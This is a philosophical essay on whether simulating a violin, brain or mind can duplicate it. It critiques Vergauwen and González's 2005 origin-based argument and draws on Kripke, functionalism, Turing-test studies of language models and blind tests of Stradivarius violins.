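# Simulation versus Duplication: Can a Simulated Violin, Brain or Mind Be More Than an Imitation?

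## What it means to simulate, imitate or duplicate something

Simulating something means reproducing its workings, or a model of them, in some other process, while duplicating it means making another one. Philosophers of science use this distinction when they ask what a computer model of a forest fire has in common with a real fire, and philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether a thinking machine would simulate a mind or duplicate one.

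Suppose an engineer records a violinist playing for an hour, and we compare the recording with a second violin from another workshop. With good equipment, the recording may sound so close to the performance that a listener behind a curtain cannot tell the two apart. The second violin will match the performance less closely, since it has its own tone and no player repeats an hour of music exactly. But a player can use it to perform other pieces, including music written after it was made, whereas the recording contains only the music of that hour. The second violin can do this because its strings, bridge and hollow wooden body act on one another much as the parts of the first do. It copies the first violin's way of making sound, while the recording copies only the sound of one performance. *On the Verisimilitude of Artificial Intelligence* (Vergauwen and González, 2005) takes up the harder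 case of intelligence and argues that simulating it, even with an accurate resemblance, does not amount to duplicating it.

The *target* is the thing being copied or modelled, here the first violin. An *imitation* matches some of the target's outward behaviour, however that behaviour is produced, so the recording is an imitation. A *simulation* is a process whose states map onto a model of the target, whatever material the process runs in. A program that calculates, instant by instant, how far each string has moved and how the wood responds simulates a violin even without a loudspeaker, because its numbers correspond to quantities in a physicist's model of the instrument. A *duplicate* is a second thing that has the target's relevant properties and works by the same relevant causes, where a stated description determines what is relevant. The second violin duplicates the first under the description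 "violin", but probably not under "violin with exactly this tone".

The idea of a duplicate is hard to use without the clause about a stated description. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper about brain-like computer chips, explains why. If a duplicate had to share every causal power of its target, duplicating a Chinese speaker's brain would mean copying all of that person's memories and emotions, even though nobody needs those particular memories to understand Chinese.

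### Four ways for a copy to match

A copy can match its target in outward behaviour, in mechanism (the parts and causes inside a system that produce its behaviour), in kind or in historical origin. It can match in some of these ways and not others, and most disputes over whether something is "real" are about which ways should count.

Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck matched some of a living duck's outward behaviour, but its intricate internal mechanism was not a duck's. The Open University's *What was being built?* classes it as a simulacrum, something that has the appearance of another thing but not its substance, and asks whether a perfect simulacrum could ever be the real thing. The answer is less obvious for an artificial heart. It pumps blood without muscle cells and does not belong to the natural kind that biologists call hearts, yet *From Simulating to Duplicating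 the Brain* counts it as a duplicate. That seems right if a heart is described as a "pump for the circulation", but not if it is described as an "organ that grows with the body".

The chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, from an older edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives several more examples. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea in the laboratory. Chemists agreed that the product was urea, despite its unusual origin, because it had all the right physical properties. Artificial sweeteners are also sweeteners, even though many are quite different molecules from sugar, because the word covers anything that sweetens. But a flower is part of a plant, so artificial flowers are not flowers, however good they look.

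Other names depend on a thing's history. A wine chemically identical to Château Latour would not be Château Latour if someone made it elsewhere, and a perfect copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) accepts such distinctions as protections for rights that grow out of history. But he insists that the perfect counterfeit is exactly as good a wine, and he calls the belief that origin alone makes some deeper difference "origin chauvinism". He takes the extreme case of an atom-for-atom duplicate of a living person. It might have no legal claim to that person's belongings, but Dennett thinks it absurd to deny that it would be a conscious, feeling person. The duplicate would belong to the same kind, person, without being the same individual.

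Russell and Norvig conclude that convention decides whether a thing's behaviour or its origin matters. This is plausible for wine labels and signatures but less so for urea, since a chemist who refused to call Wöhler's product urea could not have named a reaction in which it behaved differently from natural urea. They add that no convention exists for artificial minds.

### Two senses of "simulation"

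A common objection to machine intelligence is that a computer that simulates intelligence does not have any, just as René Magritte's painting of a pipe is not a pipe. Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* (2007) sets out the philosopher Jack Copeland's reply, which distinguishes two senses of "simulation". In the first sense, a simulation lacks essential features of the original, as the painted pipe does. In the second, it is exactly like the original except that someone has produced it by unusual means, perhaps in a laboratory. Artificial coal, for example, could share every characteristic of natural coal except how it formed. One can also imagine an artificial voice with all the qualities of a natural speaker's, although some attempts fall well short.

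The objection that machine intelligence would be "only a simulation" assumes the first sense without argument. It takes for granted that something essential would be missing, which is the point in dispute. The word "real" can beg the question in the same way. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) observes that if "real" just means "natural", then nothing synthetic is real, and the question about machines has a trivial, uninformative answer.

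Calling a process a simulation also doesn't establish that it is the real thing. A process whose states map onto a model of a violin shares some structure with the violin by definition, but it may share nothing else. Anyone who calls the process a mere simulation has to say what feature is missing, and anyone who calls it the real thing has to show that it lacks no essential feature.

### One function, several materials

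*Functionalism* holds that the essential feature of a mental state is its causal role, so any system in which something plays that role has the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays this role in humans, then humans are in pain when those fibres fire, and a Martian is also in pain when activity in a silicon circuit plays the same role.

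Functionalists were reacting against two earlier positions. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, which appears to rule out pain in any creature whose brain differs enough from ours. Behaviourists tried to explain the mind through dispositions to behave, but a skilled actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, and a stoic can feel pain without showing it. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, which includes links to beliefs and desires as well as to injuries and winces, so the actor does not meet their definition of pain. Of the four ways of matching, they require the copy to match in mechanism, which takes more than the same outward behaviour but does not require the same material.

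The underlying idea, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*, is that different physical things can perform the same function. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in 1967 by observing that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, although their brains differ greatly. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the examples of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees, and software, which runs on many kinds of hardware.

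Some functions are *medium-independent*, meaning that one can describe them fully without mentioning a material. One kind of logic gate, an elementary switching part of a computer, gives an "on" signal only when both of its inputs are on, and that rule describes its function completely whether the builder uses transistors or water valves. Most people accept, as Russell and Norvig's chapter points out, that a computer simulation of addition is addition and that a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. A related idea is the *organisational invariant*, a property that stays the same whenever the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts stays the same. Many functionalists think that having a mind is such a property. Weight is not, because a builder can keep the pattern and use heavier parts.

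Biological naturalists, of whom John Searle is the best known, hold that mental states depend on properties of neurons that a program need not share, though they have not specified which properties. There are also doubts about how often nature uses different materials for one function. A favourite example of this was a group of ferrets that could apparently still see after experimenters redirected their optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. According to Polger, sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. If so, the usual mechanism for sight had partly re-formed, which weakens the example but does not show that silicon could not do the job of neurons.

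### The imitation game and two questions

The best-known test for a copy of a mind is based only on outward behaviour. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must decide from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. Typed answers keep voice and appearance from affecting the decision, since Turing saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He separately predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes.

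When a machine performs well, one question is whether tests of its behaviour over a limited range can show that it reproduces the target.

Turing recognised this difficulty in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance", which Turing took to cover devices such as a record of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. Turing then imagined an examiner who asks why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and who keeps getting sensible replies. A record cannot give such replies because, like the recorded violin, it cannot respond to a changed request.

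The general reason for asking further questions, according to Harnad, is that there are always more ways to produce a fragment of what a system does than to produce all of it. Many devices can play chess, but far fewer could also do everything else a person does, so a match over a small fragment reveals little about mechanism. The extreme case is a *lookup table*, a stored list that gives an output for each input without working anything out. For any finite set of test questions, some such list contains all the right answers. The limit is more definite for models that computers learn from examples. Success within the *training range*, the span of the examples, does not guarantee success at *extrapolation*, which means giving outputs for inputs outside that range.

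Language models, programs that learn to produce text from large collections of it, have now passed versions of Turing's game, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human in 73 per cent of games. Without those instructions the figure was 36 per cent. Most interrogators made small talk, but they were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for derailing such programs. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. Temtsin suspects that short games explain the earlier passes. That may be part of it, but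 Temtsin tested the older GPT-4, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a later model passed a three-party game in Finnish.

All of these games test imitation of a generic human being. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested imitation of a particular person. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages and let the author's friends and colleagues question it. The interrogators picked the system over a human friend posing as the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the system copied the author. It does show that passing as a particular person is a different achievement from passing as human, and that testing it requires judges who know that person.

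The other question, which remains even if the evidence is complete, is whether a machine that reproduced all of the behaviour would still be missing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people sometimes use Turing's name for the claim that the right behaviour is logically sufficient for a mind. That claim is much stronger than treating good answers as evidence, and no number of games could establish it. Turing himself appealed to ordinary manners, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts and we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it.

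"All of the behaviour" can mean several things. Harnad describes four increasingly demanding levels at which a machine could match a person: as a lifelong pen-pal, as a robot that also deals with objects and people, in its internal workings, and in every physical respect. He imagines learning that nine friends of forty years are artificial, three from each of the top three levels, and thinks nobody could justify taking away the civil rights of any of them. Yet he holds that no test at any level can establish that a candidate has a mind, because the only way to be certain is to be that candidate.

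A strict behaviourist must say that a simulated mind that behaved exactly like a real one would lack nothing. A functionalist may disagree, since different internal states can produce the same replies. Searle's objection concerns *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief might be about Brussels. His Chinese room argument aims to show that a program could converse perfectly and still not understand what its words were about.

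## A computer program that passes for a Stradivarius: the 2005 argument

Vergauwen and González agree with Searle that simulating intelligence does not duplicate it, but they wanted an argument that avoided the "fuzzy notion of understanding" and the many replies to the Chinese room. They chose an example with no artificial mind in it. Two thieves steal Antonio Stradivari's original handbook for making violins and follow it exactly. Researchers have credited the sound of his violins to the varnish, the wood, a fungus that improved the wood, or a little ice age that made the wood denser. The story supposes that it was the fungus, and that the fungus has since died out. The thieves therefore cannot reproduce the sound, although their replicas are good enough to cheat several buyers. (The example takes the superior sound for granted, which later blind tests of actual violins have put in doubt.)

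A computer program then does better than the thieves. Its programmers name it MESSIAH, after a celebrated violin that Stradivari made in 1716. In the "Stradivarius test", a violinist plays a limited set of compositions at the judges' request, and MESSIAH plays the same compositions through a high-fidelity sound system. The judges listen to both through headphones and must decide which is the Stradivarius. MESSIAH also reproduces the noises a human player makes and, very rarely, a mistake, so that it does not sound suspiciously perfect. Most of the judges cannot tell the difference, so the program passes. Vergauwen and González conclude that it still has not duplicated the performance of a Stradivarius and never could.

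Vergauwen and González model the test on Turing's game. As they read it, a computer passes by deceiving at least seven in ten interrogators, a higher proportion than Turing himself predicted. Their argument does not depend on this figure, because they would deny that MESSIAH had duplicated anything even if it fooled every judge.

The thieves lack an ingredient, so their violins sound worse. MESSIAH uses no wood at all, yet it sounds right to the judges. If it is not a duplicate, the reason can't be a fault they could hear. Vergauwen and González think the reason is its origin.

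### Verisimilitude and persuasion

"Verisimilitude" means the appearance of truth, and Vergauwen and González take their account of it from the theory of fiction, starting with a 1991 book by Marie-Laure Ryan. Ryan holds that readers take a fictional world to be as much like the real one as the text allows, which she calls the *principle of minimal departure*. If a character called Jones drinks plenty of water and stays thirsty, and the author doesn't explain why, the story stops making sense, because readers assume that water quenches thirst. But if Jones finds a strange "H3O water" on Mars that quenches his thirst and also makes his age spots fade, readers can accept it. A believable story has to imitate the real-world properties that matter to the plot, and it can leave the rest unspecified.

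For Ryan, minimal departure is a rule readers follow to fill in what a text leaves out. Vergauwen and González turn it into a standard for the text itself, and then for computer programs. A program has verisimilitude if it departs so little from actual intelligence that people take it for the real thing. They note that a reader of fiction agrees to pretend, while an interrogator in Turing's game does not know that the other party is a machine.

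They therefore hold that a simulation in artificial intelligence succeeds if and only if it can persuade people that it has duplicated intelligence. They follow Putnam in saying that artificial intelligence's notional task is to simulate intelligence and not to duplicate it, so they are not predicting that the field will fail. They think a program could simulate intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

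Persuasion is an unstable standard because it depends on the audience. The same program might fool tired judges but not alert ones. Harnad thinks that fooling 70 per cent of people once is scientifically meaningless, and that a successful candidate must really have the capacity to correspond as a person does, for a lifetime if need be. Vergauwen and González could reply that they are only measuring how well a program produces an illusion, and that the audience is the right judge of that. This reply is fair for novels and conjuring tricks, but an engineer may want a simulated violin to find out how a thinner top would change the tone, and a model could be excellent for that without fooling anyone.

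Rapaport (2026), writing about language models, also argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. But Rapaport considers passing or failing a Turing test irrelevant to the social and moral problems of taking a model's output at face value. So for Rapaport, the fact that users are persuaded may cause trouble, whereas Vergauwen and González make persuasion the goal.

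### The argument in steps

Vergauwen and González do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Most judges cannot distinguish MESSIAH's performance from that of an authentic Stradivarius.
2. Being able to conceive of something does not show that it is possible.
3. If one thing has a different origin from another, it can at most resemble the other and can never be identical to it.
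4. The performance of a Stradivarius originates in Stradivari's way of making violins and in his materials, while MESSIAH's originates in a program.
5. So MESSIAH's performance cannot be identical to that of a Stradivarius, even if we can conceive that it is.
6. A copy that cannot be identical to its target cannot duplicate it.
7. So MESSIAH cannot duplicate the performance by simulating it.
8. Human intelligence depends on its biological origin as the performance of a Stradivarius depends on its origin.
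9. So no program can duplicate human intelligence by simulating it.

They do not state premise 6, but without it nothing about duplication follows from the claim about identity.

Premise 2 is a reply to opponents who say that a program could duplicate the sound in principle, since we can easily imagine one doing so. Vergauwen and González borrow an example from Putnam, in which we imagine experiences that would convince us that water is not H2O. But according to the philosopher Saul Kripke, if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. The possibility at issue is *metaphysical*, meaning it concerns how things could have been, whatever anyone knows or believes.

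The reply works against that opponent, but removing a reason to think duplication is possible does not provide a reason to think it is impossible. In the case of water, the impossibility follows from a chemical discovery and the principle that a true identity is necessarily true. The violin case needs comparable grounds for impossibility, and the claim about origin is the only candidate.

Vergauwen and González depend on the claim about origin more than they acknowledge, because they treat two different conclusions as one. For most of the paper they argue that simulation does not *entail* duplication, but in their closing pages they write that simulation *excludes* it. Let S stand for "it simulates the target", D for "it duplicates the target" and □ for "necessarily". The first conclusion is ¬□(S → D), which means that something could simulate the target without duplicating it. The second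 is □(S → ¬D), which means that nothing could do both. The first is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who treats a passed test as proof, but it does not imply the second. For example, being a musician does not entail being a pianist, yet many musicians are pianists.

### What Kripke claimed about the table

Kripke asked his audience whether a wooden table in the lecture room could have been made from a completely different block of wood, or from Thames water hardened into ice. We can imagine an ice table that looks the same and stands in the same place, but Kripke thought we would then be imagining another table, not the same table with a different origin.

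His claim is about which individual table a thing is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) summarizes his view that tables can be made of materials other than wood, but this wooden table could not have been. The ice table has a different origin from the wooden one, but it is still a table. Vergauwen and González quote this passage in full, including the words "another table", yet they use it to argue that a thing with a different origin can only resemble the original.

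The same difficulty appears in the main argument for Kripke's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism* explains a version by Nathan Salmon, in which a carpenter makes table *a* from some wood, *m*, and could also make a table from separate wood, *m\**. Table *a* could then exist alongside a table *b* made from *m\**. These would be different tables, since one table cannot have two completely different material origins. Salmon adds that any table made from *m\** would have to be *b*, so *a* could not have come from *m\**. But he assumes from the start that someone could make a table from other wood, so his argument cannot be used to show that other wood would yield only the likeness of a table.

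The view has difficulties even as a claim about individuals. The same wood could have become a folding table instead of a pedestal table, so Salmon has to add that the carpenter follows the same plan. But if repairers gradually replace every part of a table, and someone builds another table from the old parts to the original plan, then two tables have the same original wood and the same plan, and the argument needs a further amendment.

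Small differences cause another problem. Most people would accept that *a* could have come from wood that differed by one molecule. If we repeat that step for each molecule, *a* could have come from entirely different wood, which is what Kripke denied. Salmon blocks this argument by denying that whatever is possibly possible is possible, which conflicts with the standard logic of metaphysical possibility. Graeme Forbes treats the problem as a puzzle about vagueness, like the question of how many grains make a heap. Neither difficulty refutes Kripke, but both make his claim an uncertain basis for proving that something is impossible.

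Another problem with the step to duplication is that "identical" can mean either "one and the same thing" or "exactly alike". Kripke uses the first meaning, and in that sense no duplicate is ever identical to its target, because there would then be only one thing. If that were enough to rule out duplication, Stradivari could not have duplicated one of his own violins. Vergauwen and González mention Socrates and Plato, who share the defining properties of human beings. The two had different parents, and on Kripke's view neither could have been the other, yet they belong to the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* likewise treats being human and coming from a particular sperm and egg as separate examples of essential properties.

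Vergauwen and González could answer that origin defines some kinds. PhilPapers' *Essence and Essentialism* notes that an essence can belong to an individual or a kind, and can be historical or non-historical. "Stradivarius" appears to name a historical kind, since only something that came from Stradivari counts as one. If so, Vergauwen and González are right that MESSIAH is not a Stradivarius. But an atom-for-atom copy from a modern laboratory would not be one either, for the same reason that Dennett's perfect counterfeit is not Château Latour. This conclusion follows from how we use the name, and doesn't settle whether the copy is a violin or sounds the same.

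### A new violin and a laboratory diamond

Premise 3 has the odd implication that a violin a good maker finished last year merely resembles a violin. The new instrument differs from every Stradivarius in its maker, wood and century, and under the premise a different origin leaves only resemblance.

Vergauwen and González surely do not believe this. They could naturally reply that the new violin has the right *type* of origin, because a maker carved the wood, glued the plates together and fitted the strings. But they would then need a way to decide which features of an origin belong to the type. The maker's nationality presumably does not. Carving does, but only because it gives the wood a shape and thickness that let it vibrate in the right way, and a milling machine that did this equally well would also produce a violin. Each feature qualifies by contributing to how the finished instrument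 works, so the criterion has become mechanism instead of origin.

The right origin is not enough either. If Stradivari had carved a solid block into the shape of a violin, nobody could have played it, though it would have had the right maker, workshop and century, and perhaps the right fungus.

The diamond trade has faced a similar case. In 1956 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, defined a diamond as a "natural" mineral of essentially pure carbon with a particular crystal structure. Mined stones were the only diamonds on the market at the time, according to a passage quoted in National Jeweler. The FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) dropped the word "natural", because laboratory-made stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties "are also diamonds". Sellers who call such stones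 "cultured" must still make clear that they did not come from a mine. The FTC has also warned marketers not to suggest that "simulated" diamonds, unlike laboratory-made ones, share the properties of mined stones.

Regulators define diamonds to keep buyers from being misled, so their definition does not settle what a diamond essentially is. Still, the rules show that a stone's origin can matter to a buyer without determining whether it is a diamond. If the question is whether MESSIAH is a violin, it belongs with the simulated stones because, unlike a violin from a new workshop, it has no strings or wooden body.

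### What the judges heard

Vergauwen and González make a claim about MESSIAH's performance, and do not say that it is supposed to *be* a violin. "Performance" can mean the sound, the act of playing or what the instrument can do.

As far as the sound is concerned, MESSIAH comes close to duplicating a Stradivarius. Sound is vibration in the air, and a loudspeaker's vibrations are as real as a string's. Without the sound system the program would only produce numbers, but with it MESSIAH has a physical effect, unlike Searle's example of a simulated digestion, which cannot digest a pizza. The judges also hear the Stradivarius through headphones, so it is hard to dismiss MESSIAH's sound as unreal because it comes from an electrically driven membrane without dismissing the sound of the Stradivarius too.

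Even if the judges hear no difference between the sounds, a laboratory instrument might detect one. But the sounds could in principle match in pitch, loudness and tone to any desired precision. The program would then have duplicated its target if the target is described as "sound with these acoustic properties", but not if it is described as "sound of a bowed string".

Vergauwen and González's best answer is in a footnote, which says that human and machine intelligence have different origins and set off "two different causal processes". The preprint adds that, as Vergauwen and González understand Searle, a simulation of mental life can be convincing without reproducing the causal powers that produce mental life. Applied to the violin, the point would be that strings, a bridge and a wooden body produce one sound, while a program and a membrane produce the other. This is true, and it is a better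 objection than the one about Stradivari's workshop because it concerns the performance itself. But how much it matters depends on what the copy is for. Dancers who need music can use either source, but a violinist who wants to practise bowing needs the strings.

### Impossible, or an empirical question?

Vergauwen and González declare duplication by simulation metaphysically impossible. They then discuss Searle's remark that anyone who exactly duplicated the causes of thought could duplicate the effects. Searle called whether this could be done "an empirical question". Vergauwen and González add that whether the violins' performance can be duplicated "by running programs" is also an empirical question.

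The two statements are not quite a formal contradiction, because someone could need evidence to discover that a thing is impossible. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, even though, on Kripke's view, this is a necessary truth. But Vergauwen and González have already given their answer without any experiments on violins.

In their next sentence, they write that duplication, if it is possible, will come from reproducing the conditions under which Stradivari, Guarneri, Amati and other craftsmen worked in Cremona. That is a project for violin makers and biologists, and it does not consist of running a program. Elsewhere they say that duplicating intelligence, if it could be done, "would involve no simulation whatsoever". So they probably mean that pure simulation cannot duplicate the performance but reproducing the causes might, in which case the words "by running programs" are a slip.

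This makes the paper consistent but undermines its appeal to Kripke. A modern workshop that revived the fungus would use different trees and have a different maker, so its violins would have a different origin in Kripke's sense. If they could still duplicate the performance, duplication does not depend on a violin's history. The relevant conditions also cannot include having Stradivari as the maker, because violins by Guarneri and Amati are not Stradivariuses. The argument then rests only on the principle that the same causes have the same effects.

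Another problem is that the claim about pure simulation may become true by definition. If "simulation" has the first of Copeland's two senses, in which something essential is missing, then no simulation is a duplicate. In a broader sense, some simulations might also contain the relevant causes, and we would have to examine each process to find out.

### From violins to intelligence

Vergauwen and González extend the argument to intelligence by analogy, saying that it "likewise" depends on many biological conditions that pure simulation cannot reproduce. They do not list the conditions or explain why each is necessary. A large number of conditions might only make the task very difficult rather than impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar criticism of a later book by Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that nobody can perfectly model the human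 neurocognitive system. Rapaport replies that they show such a model to be impossible in practice with current mathematics, but not logically impossible.

The phrase "human intelligence" has the same double meaning as "Stradivarius violin". If it means the intelligence of human beings, no machine can have it, just as no new violin can be a Stradivarius. But a machine could lack human intelligence in this sense and still be intelligent. Vergauwen and González's argument works only if intelligence itself is a historical kind. Harnad gives a reason to doubt this. He asks whether cars or robots would stop being machines if they grew on trees. He thinks we can't learn anything about whether something has a mind from whether it is natural or man-made.

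They could have found better support in Donald Davidson's work. In a thought experiment from 1987, lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and defends his philosophical views. In a passage reproduced in *Davidson's Externalisms* (2009), Davidson denies that Swampman recognises anyone, because it has never met anyone before. He also denies that it means anything by "house", because it did not learn the word in a context that would give it a meaning. The theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* also lend some support. They hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on biological functions, which many of their defenders explain by a history of natural selection.

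If Davidson is right, a perfect physical copy can lack something mental because of its past. This would be an argument from origin about thought itself, not just about a name. But it is controversial, since many philosophers think that what a system represents depends only on its present structure. It also doesn't support the claim that intelligence needs a biological origin. On Davidson's view, Swampman is made of the right materials but can't think because it lacks a history of learning and use, which a machine could have. Teleological theories that require natural selection would be harder for a machine to satisfy, unless another process, such as design or training, can also give its states functions.

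Vergauwen and González have a second argument about intelligence, which does not depend on origin. A belief that Brussels is the capital of Belgium relates a person to a proposition, which is what the person believes. They object that functionalism does not identify any physical relation between the two, so it cannot explain why the belief is about Brussels. They conclude that pure simulation cannot duplicate intentionality. But they say only that functionalist theory "as it now stands" does not explain this, which does not make duplication impossible. People have beliefs about Brussels even though there is no agreed explanation of how their brains do this either.

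In the same passage they use Kripke's argument against identifying pain with a type of brain state. We can imagine beings with a different physical constitution that feel pain, so the connection between pain and our kind of brain seems not to be necessary. They had earlier said that imagining something does not prove it possible, but Kripke has a reason to make an exception for pain. Something can seem to be water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain, so we cannot be mistaking an imagined imitation of pain for the real thing. The argument still does not help their case about origin, because if pain could occur in a body quite unlike ours, human biology is not essential to every mental state. They even agree with the philosopher John Haldane that restricting psychology to things with human neurophysiology would be "an absurd ontological imperialism". They can still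 insist that mental states require some kind of biology, but they give no reason for that requirement.

### The limited set of compositions

There is another reason to hesitate over MESSIAH, which Vergauwen and González do not develop. The program played only the pieces in the test, and they never say how it works. One version might contain a stored recording of each piece, while another might calculate how the strings and the wooden body move. Both could pass the test, and both would be equally successful by the criterion of persuasion.

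To tell them apart, a judge could ask for a piece outside the set, or ask the player to pluck the strings, use a mute or tune the lowest string down a tone. A Stradivarius responds to each change, while the program with stored recordings has no recording to play. The program that calculates the motion might produce the right sound, or it might fail where its model leaves something out, such as the effect of a mute on the bridge. In the original test, the judges don't learn how the player would respond to such requests. If they assume it could go on to play any piece they liked, they are filling that gap from what they know about violins, much as Ryan's readers fill in a fictional world.

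Vergauwen and González could reply that the limit is only a detail of the story. Even if MESSIAH could produce anything the judges asked for, it would still have the wrong origin, so their conclusion would not change. They would be right, which means that the two objections are independent. For example, a new violin can play an unfamiliar piece even though it has a different origin from a Stradivarius, while a recording of a Stradivarius comes from the right violin but can't play a new piece.

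Of the two objections, only the one about the limited set of pieces is convincing. The argument from origin shows that MESSIAH is not a particular old violin or a product of Stradivari's workshop, but this was already known without a listening test. The limited set gives the judges a reason to withhold judgement until they have heard new pieces, and that reason applies equally to wooden violins and software. It does not show that a program must fail on new pieces, and a wider test might show that it succeeds.

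## Real violins and simulated violins under test

Vergauwen and González's story assumes that Stradivari's violins sound better than others and that nobody has fully explained why. Until 2010, though, nobody had run a well-controlled test of whether violinists prefer these instruments when they don't know which violin they are playing.

### Blind tests of old and new violins

For *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), the acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz, the violin maker Joseph Curtin and colleagues ran such a test in a hotel room in Indianapolis during an international violin competition. Twenty-one experienced violinists compared three new violins with three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", the most celebrated makers of their period. Together the old violins were worth about $10 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones. The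 players wore darkened welders' goggles in a dim room, and a dab of scent under each chinrest hid any telltale smell. The researcher who laid out the violins wore goggles too, which made the test *double-blind*. These precautions matter because knowing the price of something can change how people experience it. In a wine tasting that the paper cites, people reported more pleasure from a wine when they were told it cost more.

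In one task the players tried two violins for a minute each and said which they preferred. They did not know that every pair contained an old violin and a new one. On average they chose the old violin in 3.7 of 9 pairs. Most of the shortfall from an even split came from a single Stradivarius of about 1700, which did badly against every new violin, while the other five instruments did about equally well. These quick judgements may not be very reliable, since only 11 of the 21 players made the same choice when a pair was repeated.

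The players then had twenty minutes with all six violins to choose the one they would most like to take home. Thirteen chose a new violin, and eight of them chose the same one. Only one player chose the Stradivarius of about 1700, and six named it as their least favourite. When the researchers asked where the chosen violin came from, three players correctly identified it as old or new, seven were wrong and seven had no idea. One player, who later won a prize at the competition, chose a new violin and said, "I hope it's an [old] Italian."

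Several well-known soloists objected that a hotel room is no place to judge a concert instrument. Fritz replied that touring soloists play in hotel rooms all the time. According to Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*, one exasperated critic, the violinist Hugues Borsarello, rang Fritz and offered to help design a better experiment. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2014) reported the result in *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*. Ten soloists tested twelve violins, including five by Stradivari, for 75 minutes each in a rehearsal room and a 300-seat concert hall near Paris. When asked to choose a replacement for their own violin on an imaginary concert tour, six of the ten chose a new one. The soloists also made 69 guesses about the age of particular violins. They got 33 right and 31 wrong, and the other 5 were too vague to count.

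Listener tests also count against the claim that old violins have an advantage in *projection*, meaning how well the sound carries to a distant listener, especially over an orchestra. Players can't judge this properly from behind the instrument, so Fritz, Curtin and colleagues seated 55 listeners in the hall near Paris and 82 in a larger one in New York for *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017). A soloist, hidden by a screen that let sound through, played the same short passage on a new violin and a Stradivarius, then repeated both. On a scale from 0 to 1, listeners judged the new violins to project better by an average of 0.19 in Paris, with or without an orchestra, and by 0.27 in New York. The New York listeners also preferred the new violins, again by 0.27.

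In a separate part of the Paris test, seven soloists played their own violins with the orchestra, and the listeners guessed whether each violin was old or new. They were right 45 per cent of the time. The first violin was old, but about 84 per cent of the listeners thought it was new.

### What remains of the superior sound

The choice of violins leaves some room for doubt. In Indianapolis the researchers picked the three new violins that impressed them most from a larger pool, but had to take the old ones as the owners lent them, without even changing a string. The soloists' test in Paris was fairer, because a preliminary blind trial narrowed down both groups. In New York the new violins had again been selected, while two of the three Stradivariuses were the only others available. Fritz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how representative their violins were. They have shown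 that very good new violins can match or beat the Stradivariuses that owners are willing to lend, but they have not ruled out that some Stradivariuses are exceptional.

*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri*, which still regards the old Cremonese violins as unique, objects more directly that live tests are flawed because listeners forget what they have just heard and the violins are not equally loud. It points to blind tests in which people could switch freely between recordings, and in which Stradivari's violins came out ahead. The objection about loudness has some force, since the New York listeners tended to prefer the violins that projected best, but a soloist needs an instrument that people can hear. Loudness also does not explain why the soloists in Paris failed to tell old violins from new. Players commonly believe that old Italian violins sound quiet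 to the person holding them, and the old violins in Paris did sound quieter, so the soloists had a useful clue and still guessed no better than chance.

According to *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, establishing that Stradivari's violins sound better would require experienced violinists to generally prefer the old instruments and reliably recognise them under blind conditions. So far they have done neither in the live tests. The difference in sound that the 2005 story attributes to a lost fungus may therefore not exist.

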